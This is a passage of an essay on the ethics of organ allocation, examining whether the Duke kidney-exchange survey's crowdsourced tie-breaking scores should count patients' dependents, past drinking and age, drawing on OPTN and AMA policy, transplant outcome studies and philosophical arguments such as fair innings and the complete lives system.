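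The AMA report is much older than the Duke study, but its treatment of close cases applies directly to tie-breaking. The AMA accepts only very substantial differences between patients as reasons for preferring one. An 80% versus a 10% chance that a transplanted kidney will survive is a better reason than 60% versus 40%. When the differences are smaller, the AMA recommends first come, first served, because it gives everyone an equal opportunity. By that standard, social preferences should not be used to break ties.

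The OPTN's *Ethical Principles in the Allocation of Human Organs* uses three principles: utility, justice and respect for persons. Childress gave the same three in a 2021 presentation on transplantation, where he counted saving lives and life-years under utility. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* repeats the definition of utility as maximising net benefit to the community. Taken alone, that definition could include almost any benefit, such as a surgeon's future operations or a child's happiness. An earlier statement, passed by the OPTN board in 1994, is narrower. In the wording that the Organ Donation Alliance reproduces, organs are allocated by medical criteria, and utility means net medical benefit to all transplant patients as a group. A patient's children are not transplant patients, so effects on them don't count towards utility under this definition.

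The waiting-list rules ignore whether a patient is unemployed or runs a large company, and federal regulation also requires medical criteria. The OPTN's Ethics Committee applies similar reasoning to the earlier decision about who may join the list. It holds that being in prison should not by itself exclude anyone, though it does so in a white paper that is not binding policy, *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021). The committee objects to non-medical criteria partly because they invite stereotyping and judgments of people's instrumental value.

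The American rules reward one kind of service to others by giving extra points in the national kidney exchange to patients who once donated an organ. This looks like a social-worth criterion because it rests on what the patient has done for someone else. The usual defence is reciprocity, since the donor gave an organ to the system that now distributes them and may be in worse health as a result. That defence is good, but it shows that the rule against social worth has always allowed some reasons beyond the patient's own medical condition.

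### The case for counting children

Gorin (2021), in *Prioritizing Parents*, thinks that giving parents priority is a sound idea that the Seattle committee discredited. The committee favoured parents partly to keep their children off public support and partly because it approved of family men. Gorin rejects both reasons and tries to defend priority for parents without appealing to social value, treating anyone as having greater moral worth, or favouring one idea of a good life over another.

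Gorin raises two arguments of his own for giving parents priority and rejects both. The first is that parents lose more by dying because they lose their children. He replies that other people care just as intensely about their partners, their work or their gardens, and that a rule discounting those attachments would impose a view of what they should value. The second is that society must help parents carry out their duties to their children. He replies that tax breaks for parents do this without taking a life-saving treatment from someone else, and that lawyers and financial advisers have duties to their clients, but no one concludes that they should get the first ventilator.

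The argument Gorin keeps concerns the children's health. Children who lose a parent have higher rates of psychological illness and suicide, sometimes into adulthood, and those who end up in unstable foster care do worse still. Saving a parent can therefore also prevent illness and death in the children, which is part of medicine's purpose. Gorin points out that pandemic guidelines already favour front-line health workers because they keep other people alive. A 2005 American plan for an influenza pandemic also gave vaccine priority to people in regular contact with babies too young for the vaccine. If indirect health benefits count in those cases, he sees no reason to ignore them when a mother provides them. He asks only that caregiving carry some weight, perhaps as a tie-breaker or through better odds in a lottery.

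Gorin's evidence supports a narrower criterion than the Duke category, which covered children "or others who rely on the patient". He would leave out people who care for adults, partly because less research exists on what happens to those adults, and partly because officials can check far more easily whether someone has a child than whether a brother depends on them. He accepts that in principle any caregiver whose death would make others ill has the same claim.

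### Means, childlessness and the purpose of a kidney

The Kantian objection is that counting dependents treats patients as means to other people's welfare, but it is hard to say which patient could complain of this. The parent gets the kidney and is unlikely to object to the reason. The childless patient goes without a kidney, but he isn't used for anyone's benefit. His better complaint is that he has as strong a claim to treatment as the parent and loses because of a benefit to someone who has no claim to a kidney.

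Dan Brock's *Separate Spheres and Indirect Benefits* (2003) helps make this complaint more precise by separating two restrictions that the phrase "medical benefit" runs together. The first is that only health counts, which excludes benefits such as an employer's savings when a worker recovers. The second is that only the direct effects of treatment count, which excludes effects that reach other people through the patient. Gorin respects the first restriction, since he counts only the children's health, but he needs to reject the second.

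In a case from Frances Kamm's *Morality, Mortality* (1993), a rescuer can save either of two people, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm holds that the sore throat is irrelevant, because it would be wrong to deprive the first person of an equal chance to live for the sake of something so minor. Losing a parent is far more serious, so this principle doesn't refute Gorin's argument. But he can show only that bereavement raises a child's risk of illness or suicide, and most bereaved children don't die of it. A defender of equal chances could reasonably say that a modest change in a child's risk is still too small to decide which of two adults lives. Gorin could reasonably answer that serious harms to several children together justify giving their parent priority.

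Kidney exchange makes it hard to dismiss indirect benefits altogether. If one patient's donor can complete a three-way swap and another's can complete only a two-way swap, the software ranks the first patient higher because her donor makes transplants possible for more strangers. Hardly anyone thinks this is unjust. The natural explanation is that the strangers also need kidneys, so more people with a claim to a transplant get one. Giving front-line workers priority in a pandemic fits this explanation, because the people they save have the disease that the scarce treatment is for, or may soon catch it. A patient's child has a strong claim to care and protection, but not to a share of the kidney supply. If only benefits to people with a claim to the scarce treatment should count, useful donors may count and dependents may not. The disagreement is over whether to accept that restriction. Gorin's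 vaccine example doesn't settle it, because the babies faced the disease that the vaccine prevented.

People without children also have a grievance, since some couldn't have them and others made a choice they were entitled to make. Kidney failure itself reduces fertility, so a rule that favoured parents would tend to work against people who had been ill since they were young. Gorin replies that the rule passes no judgment on anyone's choices and that everyone was once a dependent child, so everyone shares in the protection. That is a fair point about people who live their whole lives under the policy, but it offers little to a childless 50-year-old whose childhood ended long before the policy began and who would only lose priority under it.

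Priority for parents is also difficult to apply. If it rests on the harm to their children, the size of that harm matters. Four children would suffer more than one, and a child with another loving parent or rich grandparents would probably suffer less. The Seattle labour leader's question about which widow could remarry was tactless and speculative, but it was the right kind of question for measuring the children's loss. Gorin can avoid such inquiries by using parental status alone, which is easy to verify. But the rule will then sometimes favour the wrong person by its own standard, such as an absent father over a woman who is raising her sister's children without papers to prove it.

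The case for counting dependents is also weaker for kidneys than for ventilators. A patient who loses a place in a swap normally goes back to dialysis and may be matched later, so her child faces a longer period with a sick parent and a higher risk of losing her. That is a real harm, but not an immediate death. Counting dependents plainly breaks the current rule. The AMA says so outright, and the OPTN's 1994 formula does not allow it. Gorin makes a respectable case for changing the rule in life-and-death choices, but a much less certain one for kidney exchange.

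### What do lay people think about dependents?

Lay opinion on counting dependents is mixed. Most of the people who mentioned dependents in Duke's first survey sided with Gorin and wanted them to count. In *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020) report on six focus groups with 31 people at Hannover Medical School in Germany. In sessions of about two hours, participants discussed what should decide who gets an organ and then ranked the criteria with stickers. The researchers conclude that participants would accept age and a healthy lifestyle as additional criteria, but not sex, financial status or family responsibilities.

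In the detailed results, some groups discussed care for children or other dependents, along with jobs and volunteering, and found these so difficult to judge that they considered them unusable. Participants openly disagreed about lifestyle. The only reported consensus on social characteristics was that sex and money shouldn't matter, and no group settled on a way to allocate organs. "Rejected" therefore slightly overstates how participants treated family responsibilities. They seem to have doubted that anyone could apply the criterion fairly, which is closer to Childress's practical argument than to his moral one.

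Every group suggested giving priority to people who had been willing to donate their own organs, so participants did not object to every reward for service to others. Some, particularly those with no experience of transplantation, proposed using dice, a coin or a lottery to avoid having to choose.

Oedingen and colleagues note that family responsibilities played a role in two similar British studies but not in an Australian one. The Hannover sample was small and mostly over 55, and 25 of the 31 had come through a health-education programme, so it can't establish what Germans think, let alone Americans. It does show that a researcher who wanted to include dependents in the scores couldn't assume the public would support it. People's answers may depend on the country, the wording, and whether they have to explain themselves to one another.

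### Family as a condition of treatment

Transplant centres look closely at a patient's support from family and friends before adding the patient to the waiting list. Each centre sets its own criteria, and many ask patients to show that friends or relatives will drive them to appointments, help with their medicines and watch for symptoms. Some want several people to be available for long periods. Mental-health staff also assess whether the patient is likely to follow treatment, since a recipient who stops taking anti-rejection drugs can lose the organ.

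Assessing a patient's social support is in principle a medical judgment. The centre asks who will look after the patient because the answer might predict how the transplant will go. It isn't asking about the patient's dependents. This justifies the question only if the prediction is right, and according to the OPTN, there is limited evidence that social support predicts whether a transplanted organ survives. Studies have mostly linked it to quality of life afterwards, not to the survival of the organ or the patient. People who struggle to prove they have support often have inflexible jobs, limited English, or friends in place of close relatives. The Ethics Committee concludes that access to a transplant shouldn't depend on social support, and that centres should assess practical needs, such as transport, and help patients meet them.

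Kelsey Berry, Norman Daniels and Keren Ladin similarly argued in *Should Lack of Social Support Prevent Access to Organ Transplantation?* (2019) that there is only weak evidence that requiring social support makes the best use of organs. They added that the requirement can deepen existing inequalities, intrude on patients' relationships and lead to inconsistent decisions.

Parker and Chin (2020), in *Epistemic Authority and Trust in Shared Decision Making About Organ Transplantation*, extend the criticism to psychosocial screening in general. The best available assessment tool can predict failures of support and episodes of organ rejection, but it hasn't reliably predicted survival. Its developers also tested it mostly on white, well-educated patients. Staff are more likely to judge Black patients psychologically unfit for a transplant. Centres also have a reason to be strict, because they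 can lose public funding if their survival figures are poor. Parker and Chin would still let centres turn away patients with obvious and insurmountable social problems, and they think it reasonable for professional guidelines to look for strong support. But they want centres to believe patients who say they can manage, unless rigorous evidence shows otherwise. This position allows more screening than the OPTN's committee would.

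The Duke researchers maintain that moral judgments are already part of allocation, and screening supports their claim. When a centre turns away a patient because she lives alone, with little evidence that this will affect the outcome, it is judging which risks are worth taking and who should bear them. Calling the judgment clinical only makes it harder to challenge. David Robinson, in an article that *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022) excerpts, writes that the Seattle committee, for all its faults, was honest that the choices were not purely technical. Publishing an algorithm's weights is similarly honest. Such weights may also be less biased than private judgment. Parker and Chin report that a gap between Black and white patients' rates of liver transplantation disappeared once a formula based on objective measures replaced doctors' subjective assessments.

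But that formula worked by removing social impressions, which a survey can introduce. Centres already make questionable judgments about patients' families, and that is a reason to examine those judgments rather than add others. The Duke scores wouldn't replace this screening, because they apply only to patients whom a centre has already accepted. If a later version counted dependents, a woman living alone might first struggle to get onto the list because she had no carer, and then lose a tie because she had no dependents.

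## Is a patient's past drinking a medical fact or a reason for blame?

The only fact about alcohol in the Duke survey's profiles was how much the patient drank "prior to diagnosis". Freedman and colleagues chose drinking as a "(potentially) controllable" behaviour that can contribute to kidney disease. Participants didn't learn whether alcohol had damaged the patient's kidneys, whether he had since stopped, whether anyone had ever offered him treatment, or how well a transplant was likely to go.

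When two patients differed only in drinking, at least 93% of participants chose the lighter drinker. Some may have expected the heavy drinker to start drinking again, miss his medicines and lose the kidney. Others may have thought that he had caused his own illness and should have lower priority than someone who hadn't. Both reasons lead to the same choice, and because participants couldn't declare a tie, even a weak reason of either kind was enough to decide it. In a later interview study, people gave both reasons.

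The other comparisons don't show whether participants were blaming heavy drinkers or making a medical judgment. By more than two to one, participants preferred a young light drinker with past skin cancer to a young heavy drinker with no other illness. This preference could reflect blame, since nobody chooses to have cancer, but someone who thought that skin cancer in remission was harmless and that heavy drinkers usually go back to drinking would have made the same choice for purely medical reasons.

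### Fault and prediction

A reason is backward-looking if it rests on blame for a patient's past conduct, and forward-looking if it rests on what that conduct predicts about how a transplant will go. The two kinds of reason often count against the same person, but they support different rules, as four hypothetical cases show.

| Patient | If fault is what matters | If the outcome is what matters |
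|---|---|---|
| Ruined his kidneys by drinking, sober for ten years | Lower priority | Little or no effect |
| Drank heavily, but an inherited disease destroyed her kidneys | No effect, if the fault must have caused the need | Lower priority if she is likely to start again |
| Became addicted at 15 and never had access to treatment | Little or no effect | Lower priority if he is likely to start again |
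| Never drank, but often forgets her medicines | Little or no effect | Lower priority |

A rule that penalizes past drinking as a fault requires a history of the patient's choices and opportunities, while one that penalizes it as a predictor requires evidence about outcomes. The predictive penalty has to end if that evidence fails. The number of drinks a patient had before diagnosis is weak support for either rule. *Should Alcoholics Be Deprioritized for Liver Transplantation?* (Allhoff, 2005) also separates the medical question from the moral one.

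The Duke researchers were interested in fault from the start. In an interview for The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher on the team, said that with "enough subjects" researchers could learn how people weigh the thought that "maybe it's this person's fault" against old age or skin cancer, which are nobody's fault. That is too hopeful about this survey, which can measure only how much drinking counts against a patient in total, including both blame and the expected outcome. More participants would make the estimate of that total more precise but wouldn't show how much of it is due to blame.

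A different survey could at least roughly separate medical judgment from blame. Researchers could tell participants that both patients have the same chance of doing well. Any remaining preference for the lighter drinker would then suggest that participants blamed the heavier drinker or didn't believe the chances were equal. Researchers could also say that alcohol played no part in either patient's kidney failure, which would remove the most obvious reason for blame.

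John Dickerson, a computer scientist on the project, described a different difficulty to The Outline. He had recently eaten a hamburger, and wondered whether that was a bad enough lifestyle decision to keep him out of a kidney exchange. If it wasn't, what about ten hamburgers and four beers? "Like, where do I draw that line?" he asked. He hoped a method like Duke's could help find it.

The published survey offered only two levels of drinking, one drink a month and five a day, so it couldn't show how quickly sympathy falls as drinking rises. A survey with more levels in between could. But where a line should go depends on its purpose. It belongs where the medical risk climbs if it is meant to predict outcomes, but where a reasonable person would have known to stop if it is meant to assign fault. If participants had different purposes in mind, the average of their answers would not suit either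 one.

### Should people with alcohol-related disease wait longer for a liver?

The fullest debate over these questions concerns liver transplants. Alcohol is a leading cause of liver failure, and no treatment like dialysis exists to keep patients alive when their livers fail. Until the late 1980s, most American transplant doctors didn't recommend transplants for people with alcohol-related liver disease. A Pittsburgh team then reported that these patients had one-year survival rates after transplant comparable to those of other patients, and the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme, proposed to cover those who were abstinent on the same terms as everyone else.

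*Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?* (Moss and Siegler, 1991) argues that they should not. Moss and Siegler calculated that treating alcoholics equally could add more than 30,000 candidates a year, when surgeons were performing fewer than 2,000 liver transplants a year. They proposed placing these patients lower on the list, but not banning them from it.

Moss and Siegler accept that alcoholism is a disease with hereditary causes, and they fault patients for neglecting treatment, not for being alcoholics. The disease is treatable, and liver failure usually follows 10 to 20 years of heavy drinking, so they think most patients have had time to get help. They compare the alcoholic to a diabetic, who has to take insulin every day whatever caused the illness. They think it fairer to give a first healthy liver to a child born with a fatal liver disease than a second one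 to an adult who was born with a healthy one. They deny that this ranks some lives above others, as the Seattle dialysis committee had done.

Their exceptions fit this reasoning. An abstinent patient who had never been offered treatment could still be a candidate. Poor patients have a stronger claim than rich ones, because many treatment programmes are closed to people without money or insurance.

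Carl Cohen, Martin Benjamin and colleagues argued against Moss and Siegler in the same issue of the medical journal *JAMA*. They pointed out that doctors don't ask whether a transplant candidate cheats on his taxes or neglects his parents. If fault in causing one's own illness counts, they argued, it must count for everyone, and someone would have to investigate each patient's conduct. They also held that carefully selected alcoholic patients survived about as well as others, so a poor prognosis could justify turning away an individual but not the whole group. They were arguing against outright exclusion, which Moss and Siegler hadn't proposed, but their demand for consistency applies equally to giving alcoholic patients lower priority.

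Moss and Siegler's argument also applies less well to kidneys than to livers. They rest it on the absolute scarcity of livers, whereas kidney patients can have dialysis. They treat heart patients differently partly because doctors can rarely show that one habit caused a particular case of heart disease. It is often just as hard to show that drinking caused a heavy drinker's kidney failure. They weren't writing about anything like the Duke study, so this is an inference, but their reasoning gives little support to penalizing every kidney patient who used to drink.

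### Six months without a drink

As a compromise, many transplant centres put these patients on the list only after six months without alcohol. Symeou, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical outcomes of early versus standard liver transplantation*, say that most centres worldwide still require this. They give three traditional arguments for it: sobriety before a transplant predicts sobriety afterwards, the patient's own liver may recover in the meantime, and scarce organs should go to the people least likely to damage them. All three depend on predictions that evidence can test.

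The early evidence gave the rule some support. In the Pittsburgh series, 11.5% of alcoholic patients drank again after the transplant, but the figure was 43% among those who had been sober for less than six months beforehand. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease in 2026* (Ferrarese, Perricone and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 633 patients with advanced alcohol-related cirrhosis, in which 31% improved so much after they stopped drinking that the complications of liver failure went away. The chance of such a recovery is a good medical reason, unrelated to blame, for patients to wait if they can do so safely.

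Many patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis, a sudden inflammation of the liver, can't wait through a period of sobriety before a transplant. Fewer than a quarter of those who don't respond to steroids are alive six months later. In 2011 a French and Belgian team reported on transplants for a small, strictly selected group of such patients, without first requiring a period of sobriety. Six months later 77% were alive, compared with 23% of similar patients who had no transplant, according to *Long‐Term Survival of Liver Transplantation in Alcohol‐Associated Liver Disease*.

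American results were also good. *Outcomes of Early Liver Transplantation for Patients With Severe Alcoholic Hepatitis* covers 147 recipients who had gone a median of 55 days without a drink before their transplant. Of these, 94% survived for one year and 84% for three. About a third drank again within three years, but only 17% did so persistently. Those who did had more than four times the other recipients' risk of death.

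In QuickTrans, a controlled trial in France and Belgium, 34% of early transplant recipients drank again within two years, compared with 25% of patients who had first gone six months without alcohol. Heavy drinking was also more common in the early group, but survival was similar in both.

Symeou and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 2,323 patients and found much the same. The risk of death after an early transplant was 0.94 times the risk after a standard one (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.22), which is not a statistically significant difference. The risk of drinking again was 1.37 times as high after an early transplant (0.95 to 2.00). That increase narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant in some of their further analyses.

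Over the longer term, alcohol kills few recipients directly. *Integrating an addiction team into the management of patients* followed 611 people with transplants for alcohol-related disease, and 70% were alive after ten years. Recurrent alcohol-related cirrhosis caused 13 of the 236 deaths, while cancers outside the liver caused 113. How soon a patient starts drinking again matters most. Ferrarese and colleagues report five-year survival of 95% among early recipients who stayed abstinent. Among those who soon returned to drinking, it was 62% for lighter drinkers and 53% for heavy drinkers. Patients who drank harmfully and then stopped permanently did about as well as those who never drank harmfully.

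Transplant teams had carefully chosen the patients in these figures, so other heavy drinkers might not do as well. Still, the figures show that a history of heavy drinking is no reason to rank an accepted patient lower on survival grounds. Ferrarese and colleagues find that international guidance is moving towards individual assessment, though Germany still generally requires six months of abstinence for cirrhosis, with exceptions. *Transplant Center Attitudes Toward Early Liver Transplant for Alcohol-associated Liver Disease* (Mitchell, Herrick-Reynolds and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of American centres. All 56 that replied were evaluating patients for early transplants, but another 87 didn't reply.

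Patients in a kidney exchange have also passed a centre's assessment. If the matching program then lowered their priority because past drinking suggests risk, it could count the same risk twice. The Duke study didn't examine how well past drinking predicts the failure of a transplanted kidney.

### What the public thinks about alcohol

The public has given patients with alcohol-related liver disease much lower priority for transplants than their outcomes would suggest. In Oregon, members of the public ranked 714 disorders and treatments by priority. According to *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholic Liver Disease*, they ranked liver transplants for alcohol-related disease 695th and those for other patients 364th. The review also mentions a British poll in which the public and family doctors wanted alcoholic patients to have lower priority.

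Another British survey comes closer to separating blame from prediction. In Ratcliffe's *Public preferences for the allocation of donor liver grafts for transplantation* (2000), university employees repeatedly divided 100 livers between two groups of 100 patients. The groups differed in expected years of life gained and, independently, in personal responsibility for their illness. Only two respondents, 0.7% of the total, always gave every liver to the group with the longest expected survival. Nearly everyone else cared about something besides survival, but that could have been age, waiting time or responsibility.

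*One and done?* (Huesch, 2012) reports that respondents to the same survey were also asked about this directly. 72% agreed that it was important whether alcoholism had caused a patient's liver disease, and 91% agreed that the patient's ability to survive and benefit was important. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63% must have agreed with both. The 72% isn't a pure measure of blame, because some respondents may have cared about the cause only as evidence of whether the patient would drink again.

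In a Hong Kong survey that Huesch also describes, people favoured non-drinkers over drinkers. The reason they gave most often for their choices in general was that the patients they favoured were more likely to survive and benefit. They may have meant it, but it is also more respectable to tell an interviewer that a patient is less likely to benefit than to say the patient is to blame.

None of these surveys can represent public opinion today, because most are more than 20 years old and Ratcliffe used a convenience sample from a single university. But in all of them, as in the Duke answers, many respondents held drinking against a patient when they had to choose.

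### Can blame be fair?

There is a serious case for letting responsibility count. Suppose that two patients have the same need and the same prospects, but only one can get a transplant. One of them knew the danger, turned down treatment several times and drank until his liver failed. A lottery would give the other patient an even chance of going without because of a choice she had no part in. Moss and Siegler call the drinker's lower priority unfortunate but not unfair, and they may be right in a case this clear, where he understood the risk, had a real chance to avoid it, and fell ill because he didn't take that chance.

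Addiction makes such cases rarer than they seem. Mega, Franchi and colleagues (2026), in *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation*, estimate that 75–80% of people with alcohol-related liver disease have a moderate or severe alcohol use disorder. Twin and adoption studies estimate that the disorder is about 50% heritable, and the disorder often follows untreated depression or a bereavement. The best reply is Moss and Siegler's comparison with diabetes, since an inherited tendency doesn't make treatment pointless, but the comparison holds only if patients can get treatment.

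Alcohol-related liver disease is often diagnosed too late or not at all. Mega and colleagues cite a British study of 799 people who died of it. More than half were diagnosed only in the last six months of their lives or never, although the median patient had been admitted to hospital five times in the previous five years. Many of them presumably knew that they drank too much, but few can have known that their livers were failing.

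Luck also matters, because only 10–20% of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, and genes help to determine which ones. Two friends can drink the same amount for 20 years and only one will need a transplant. Someone who defends holding patients responsible can point out that the law also punishes a reckless driver who kills someone more severely than one who gets home safely, but many people find that troubling too.

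Even where a patient is at fault, someone has to establish it. The most workable answer is to penalise only the plainest cases, such as a patient whose records show repeated refusals of treatment. This rule would be far narrower than the Duke scores, which lower the priority of anyone who had five drinks a day. But it would give patients a reason to lie if they learned that an honest answer about drinking could lose them an organ, and Mega and colleagues report that shame already keeps people from seeking help or admitting how much they drink.

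Moss and Siegler anticipated the complaint that their proposal singles out alcoholics when smokers, skiers and motorcyclists also run risks. They replied that those patients rarely compete for anything as scarce as a liver. Scarcity explains why doctors have to rank liver patients, but it doesn't justify ranking them by alcohol alone. Symeou and colleagues report that in 2023 alcohol-related disease accounted for 41.1% of adult liver recipients in the United States, and a fatty liver disease linked to obesity and diabetes accounted for another 20.3%. Anyone who wants to penalise drinkers has to explain why diet should be exempt. They could reply that diet should count too, and that an incomplete rule is better than none, but then they would have to answer Dickerson's hamburger example again. The Duke scores are a clear case of this problem, because drinking stood in for a whole category that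 included diet, exercise and drug use, yet only drinkers would lose priority.

Stigma might explain why people single out drinking for blame. Singhvi, Welch and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical Considerations of Transplantation and Living Donation*, note that patients with alcohol-related liver disease face extra requirements that other candidates don't. Many are never assessed. *Missed Diagnosis in Alcohol‐Related Hepatocellular Carcinoma* cites a finding that doctors referred only 21% of eligible patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis to a transplant centre, and connects this with negative perceptions of these patients. Survey participants may share those perceptions, since they live in the same culture as the doctors. A separate problem is that drinking records can act as a proxy for group membership.

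People can disapprove of conduct without despising a group, so some of the 72% in Ratcliffe's survey may have held a considered view about fairness. Researchers could look for the difference by asking the same people about a skier who ignored an avalanche warning and has the same prognosis and degree of fault as the drinker. Penalising the drinker but excusing the skier would suggest that something other than fault was influencing the judgment. The Duke survey had no such comparison, so its scores may reflect stigma, fair judgments about responsibility, or both.

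### Would donors stay away?

Moss and Siegler's second argument would hold even if the public were wrong. Transplantation depends on public goodwill, and they feared that support would fall if alcoholic patients routinely received more than half of all livers. *Liver Transplantation for Alcoholics with Terminal Liver Disease*, a later review, also treats this as a serious concern because donors are already scarce.

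There is some evidence that giving livers to drinkers could discourage donation. *Attitudes towards living organ donation* describes a survey in which people were much less willing to consider giving part of their liver to someone with alcohol-related disease than to someone with an immune disorder. But they were considering surgery on themselves for one particular patient, so the result doesn't show that they would leave the donor register because some livers go to drinkers. In an American survey, most respondents were at least neutral about transplants for people with alcoholic hepatitis.

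The United States has since made roughly the change in allocation that Moss and Siegler feared. Patients with alcohol-related disease received less than 10% of transplanted livers around the start of 1990 and more than 40% by 2023. People have kept donating organs, and American surgeons performed more than 49,000 organ transplants in 2025. This is weak evidence, because many things affect donation and few donors follow allocation policy, but a large backlash ought to have been visible by now.

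Taken alone, the argument about donation rates could also justify letting donors set racial conditions. Huesch recounts a case in which a white supremacist's organs went only to white recipients, as he had wished. Florida then banned racial conditions on donation, though it could have reasoned that accepting them would bring in more organs. If donation collapsed, more patients would die whatever the donors' motives, so officials can't ignore the risk. But the risk gives them reason to explain the policy to the public before they consider adopting the public's preference.

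In a kidney exchange, breaking ties against heavy drinkers may reduce the number of donors. A heavy drinker who learns that he will lose most ties has less reason to join, and if he stays away, so does his donor.

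## Is preferring younger patients unfair discrimination?

Unlike heavy drinking, old age is nobody's fault, so blame can't explain why the Duke participants held it against patients. In the first survey, 80 of 100 people named age as something that should count. In the second, age outweighed both drinking and past cancer when the attributes favored different patients. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a second set of scores using a model in which each attribute has a separate effect. The published column of scores seems to be misaligned with its row labels, since the scores fit that model only in the order in which the researchers numbered the profiles. In that order, being 70 instead of 30 divides a patient's score by about 11, heavy drinking by about 8 and past cancer by about 3.

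The count of 80 is probably inflated, as Freedman and colleagues admit, because the questionnaire used age as its example. They chose age because people had often suggested it in informal trials and kidney allocation already took some account of it, so they hoped the example would do little harm. Because there was only one version of the questionnaire, nobody can tell how many of the 80 would have thought of age unprompted. But the example can't explain the results of the second survey, in which new participants weighed age directly against the other two attributes.

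That survey has a different weakness, because its patients were all either 30 or 70. Freedman and colleagues accept that a real exchange would need more than two values for age. Somebody would then have to decide how much priority to give a patient of 50, and the right answer depends on why age matters.

### Three reasons to favour the young

One reason to prefer younger patients is that they usually have more years to gain. If a kidney transplant would add 25 years to one patient's life and eight to another's, giving the kidney to the first patient produces 17 more years of life. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, accept that this matters but think it is not enough on its own, because counting the years gained ignores who gets them.

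The economist Alan Williams defended another reason. In *Intergenerational Equity*, Williams (1997) describes the feeling that everyone is entitled to a "fair innings", a normal span of health that people often put at 70 years. On this view, people who die sooner have been cheated and those who live longer are on borrowed time. The 30-year-old has the stronger claim because he has had less life so far, whether or not he would benefit more from the transplant.

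Persad and colleagues use a similar idea in their "complete lives system". They regard people who would die young as the worst off, because they have had the fewest years. They also borrow the prudential argument that a person who had to spread life-saving treatment over her own lifetime would assign more of it to her early years, to improve her chance of growing old. Their system combines priority for the young with prognosis, the number of lives saved and lotteries between roughly equal patients. In an emergency, it also favours people whose work saves others.

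The remaining possibility is a bare preference for young people. Someone with this preference would care more about the young even if neither the years gained nor the years already lived gave a reason to.

The first two reasons can favor different patients, for example when patient A is 35 and has another serious illness, while patient B is 62 and otherwise well.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
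| Age now | 35 | 62 |
| Expected age at death without a transplant | 40 | 67 |
| Expected age at death with a transplant | 46 | 77 |
| Years gained | 6 | 10 |
| Years gained before the age of 70 | 6 | 3 |

Someone who wants to gain the most years should treat B, while someone who wants everyone to reach 70 should treat A, who would otherwise die 30 years short. A compromise could count each year after 70 as a fraction *w* of an earlier year. B's gain is then 3 + 7*w*, which equals A's gain of 6 when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who values a year after 70 at least half as much as an earlier one should therefore still choose B. Someone who simply prefers younger patients would also choose A, even if the transplant gave A only six more weeks.

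The Duke survey couldn't separate these reasons, because all of them favour a healthy 30-year-old over a healthy 70-year-old. Even fair innings does, since the older patient had just completed the traditional 70 years. But the reasons lead to different rules for other patients. If priority depends on years gained, it should fall gradually with age. A strict version of fair innings would give no priority to anyone over 70, however many years they might gain. Persad and colleagues would give the highest priority to people between roughly 15 and 40.

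A better survey could tell them apart. *A fair test of the fair innings?* describes a study that used abstract choices to test whether respondents were maximising health after treatment, following the fair-innings argument or using some other rule. The Duke researchers could have done something similar by telling participants how long each patient would live with and without the transplant.

In other studies, people who favoured the young gave both of the more respectable reasons. *Israeli Medical Experts' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Preferences in Allocating Donor Organs* (Elalouf, 2022) reviews surveys in which the public thought that younger people should have an opportunity to live and also expected them to do better after a transplant. But the strength of the preference varies a lot. In an Israeli survey it cites, 24% of respondents ranked age as the least important criterion. In another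 survey, the public's three main criteria were age, transplant outcome and time on the waiting list, while hospital clinicians left age out of their top three.

*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (Bunnik, 2023) describes an Australian study in which a large representative sample of the public gave its highest rankings mostly to principles such as need and waiting time. Health professionals, by contrast, ranked giving better kidneys to the young, or to those with the best predicted survival, near the top. The strong preference for younger patients in the Duke answers may therefore be partly due to the extreme pair of ages used and the lack of information about need.

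### The charge of ageism

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris gave a well-known reason for ignoring age. He wrote, in a line that Persad and colleagues quote, that each person's desire to stay alive deserves the same respect as anyone else's. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old who want to live both stand to lose all the life they have left. If that is the loss that matters, it is a mistake to compare how many years each would lose.

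Persad and colleagues answer that treating everyone alike would mean tossing a coin between a patient who could gain 40 years and one who could gain four months. The example is convincing, but few transplant decisions involve such a large difference, and a healthy 70-year-old might gain a decade. Harris's point is also stronger against counting future years than against fair innings. Two people can want to live equally strongly even if one has already lived 40 years longer. Harris himself set out an early version of the fair-innings argument.

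The usual reply to the charge of ageism is that age differs from sex and race because everyone passes through different ages. As Persad and colleagues note, every 65-year-old was once 25. A rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, while a rule that favours men never treats women equally. In their view, ranking older patients lower because of stereotypes is ageist, but ranking them lower because they have already had more years is not. Bunnik thinks this argument easily refutes the charge of age discrimination against the American kidney allocation rules.

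This argument works only for people who spend their whole lives under the rule. A patient who is 70 in 2026 was 30 in 1986, long before the OPTN opened its national kidney exchange, so she never had the priority that younger patients would now have over her. Her complaint resembles that of the childless 50-year-old under a rule favouring parents, although the complaint would fade as later generations grew up with the rule.

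Age is also an imperfect measure of a fair innings. Williams had in mind a span of health, so a 70-year-old who has been in and out of dialysis since 35 has had less of it than most 60-year-olds. The Duke scores would still rank that patient below a 60-year-old if the score for 60 fell anywhere between those for 30 and 70.

The normal lifespan is changing too. Hazra and colleagues revisited Williams's argument because people were living longer. They cite a United Nations projection that the number of people aged 80 or over will triple from 125 million by 2050, and they dispute the idea that longer lives place an unfair burden on the young. A rule that set the innings at 70 would seem increasingly harsh if most people came to expect to live to 85.

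Critics have also called the complete lives system unfair to small children, because it ranks an infant below a 20-year-old even though the infant has had far less life. Persad and colleagues reply that the 20-year-old has plans that need a full life to carry out, and has received years of care and education that her death would waste. The second reason comes uncomfortably close to valuing people for what others have spent on them. To avoid that, they count the investment every child is entitled to, so a poor teenager ranks as high as a rich one. In *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010), they answer two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who would also put adolescents ahead of infants but on a different basis.

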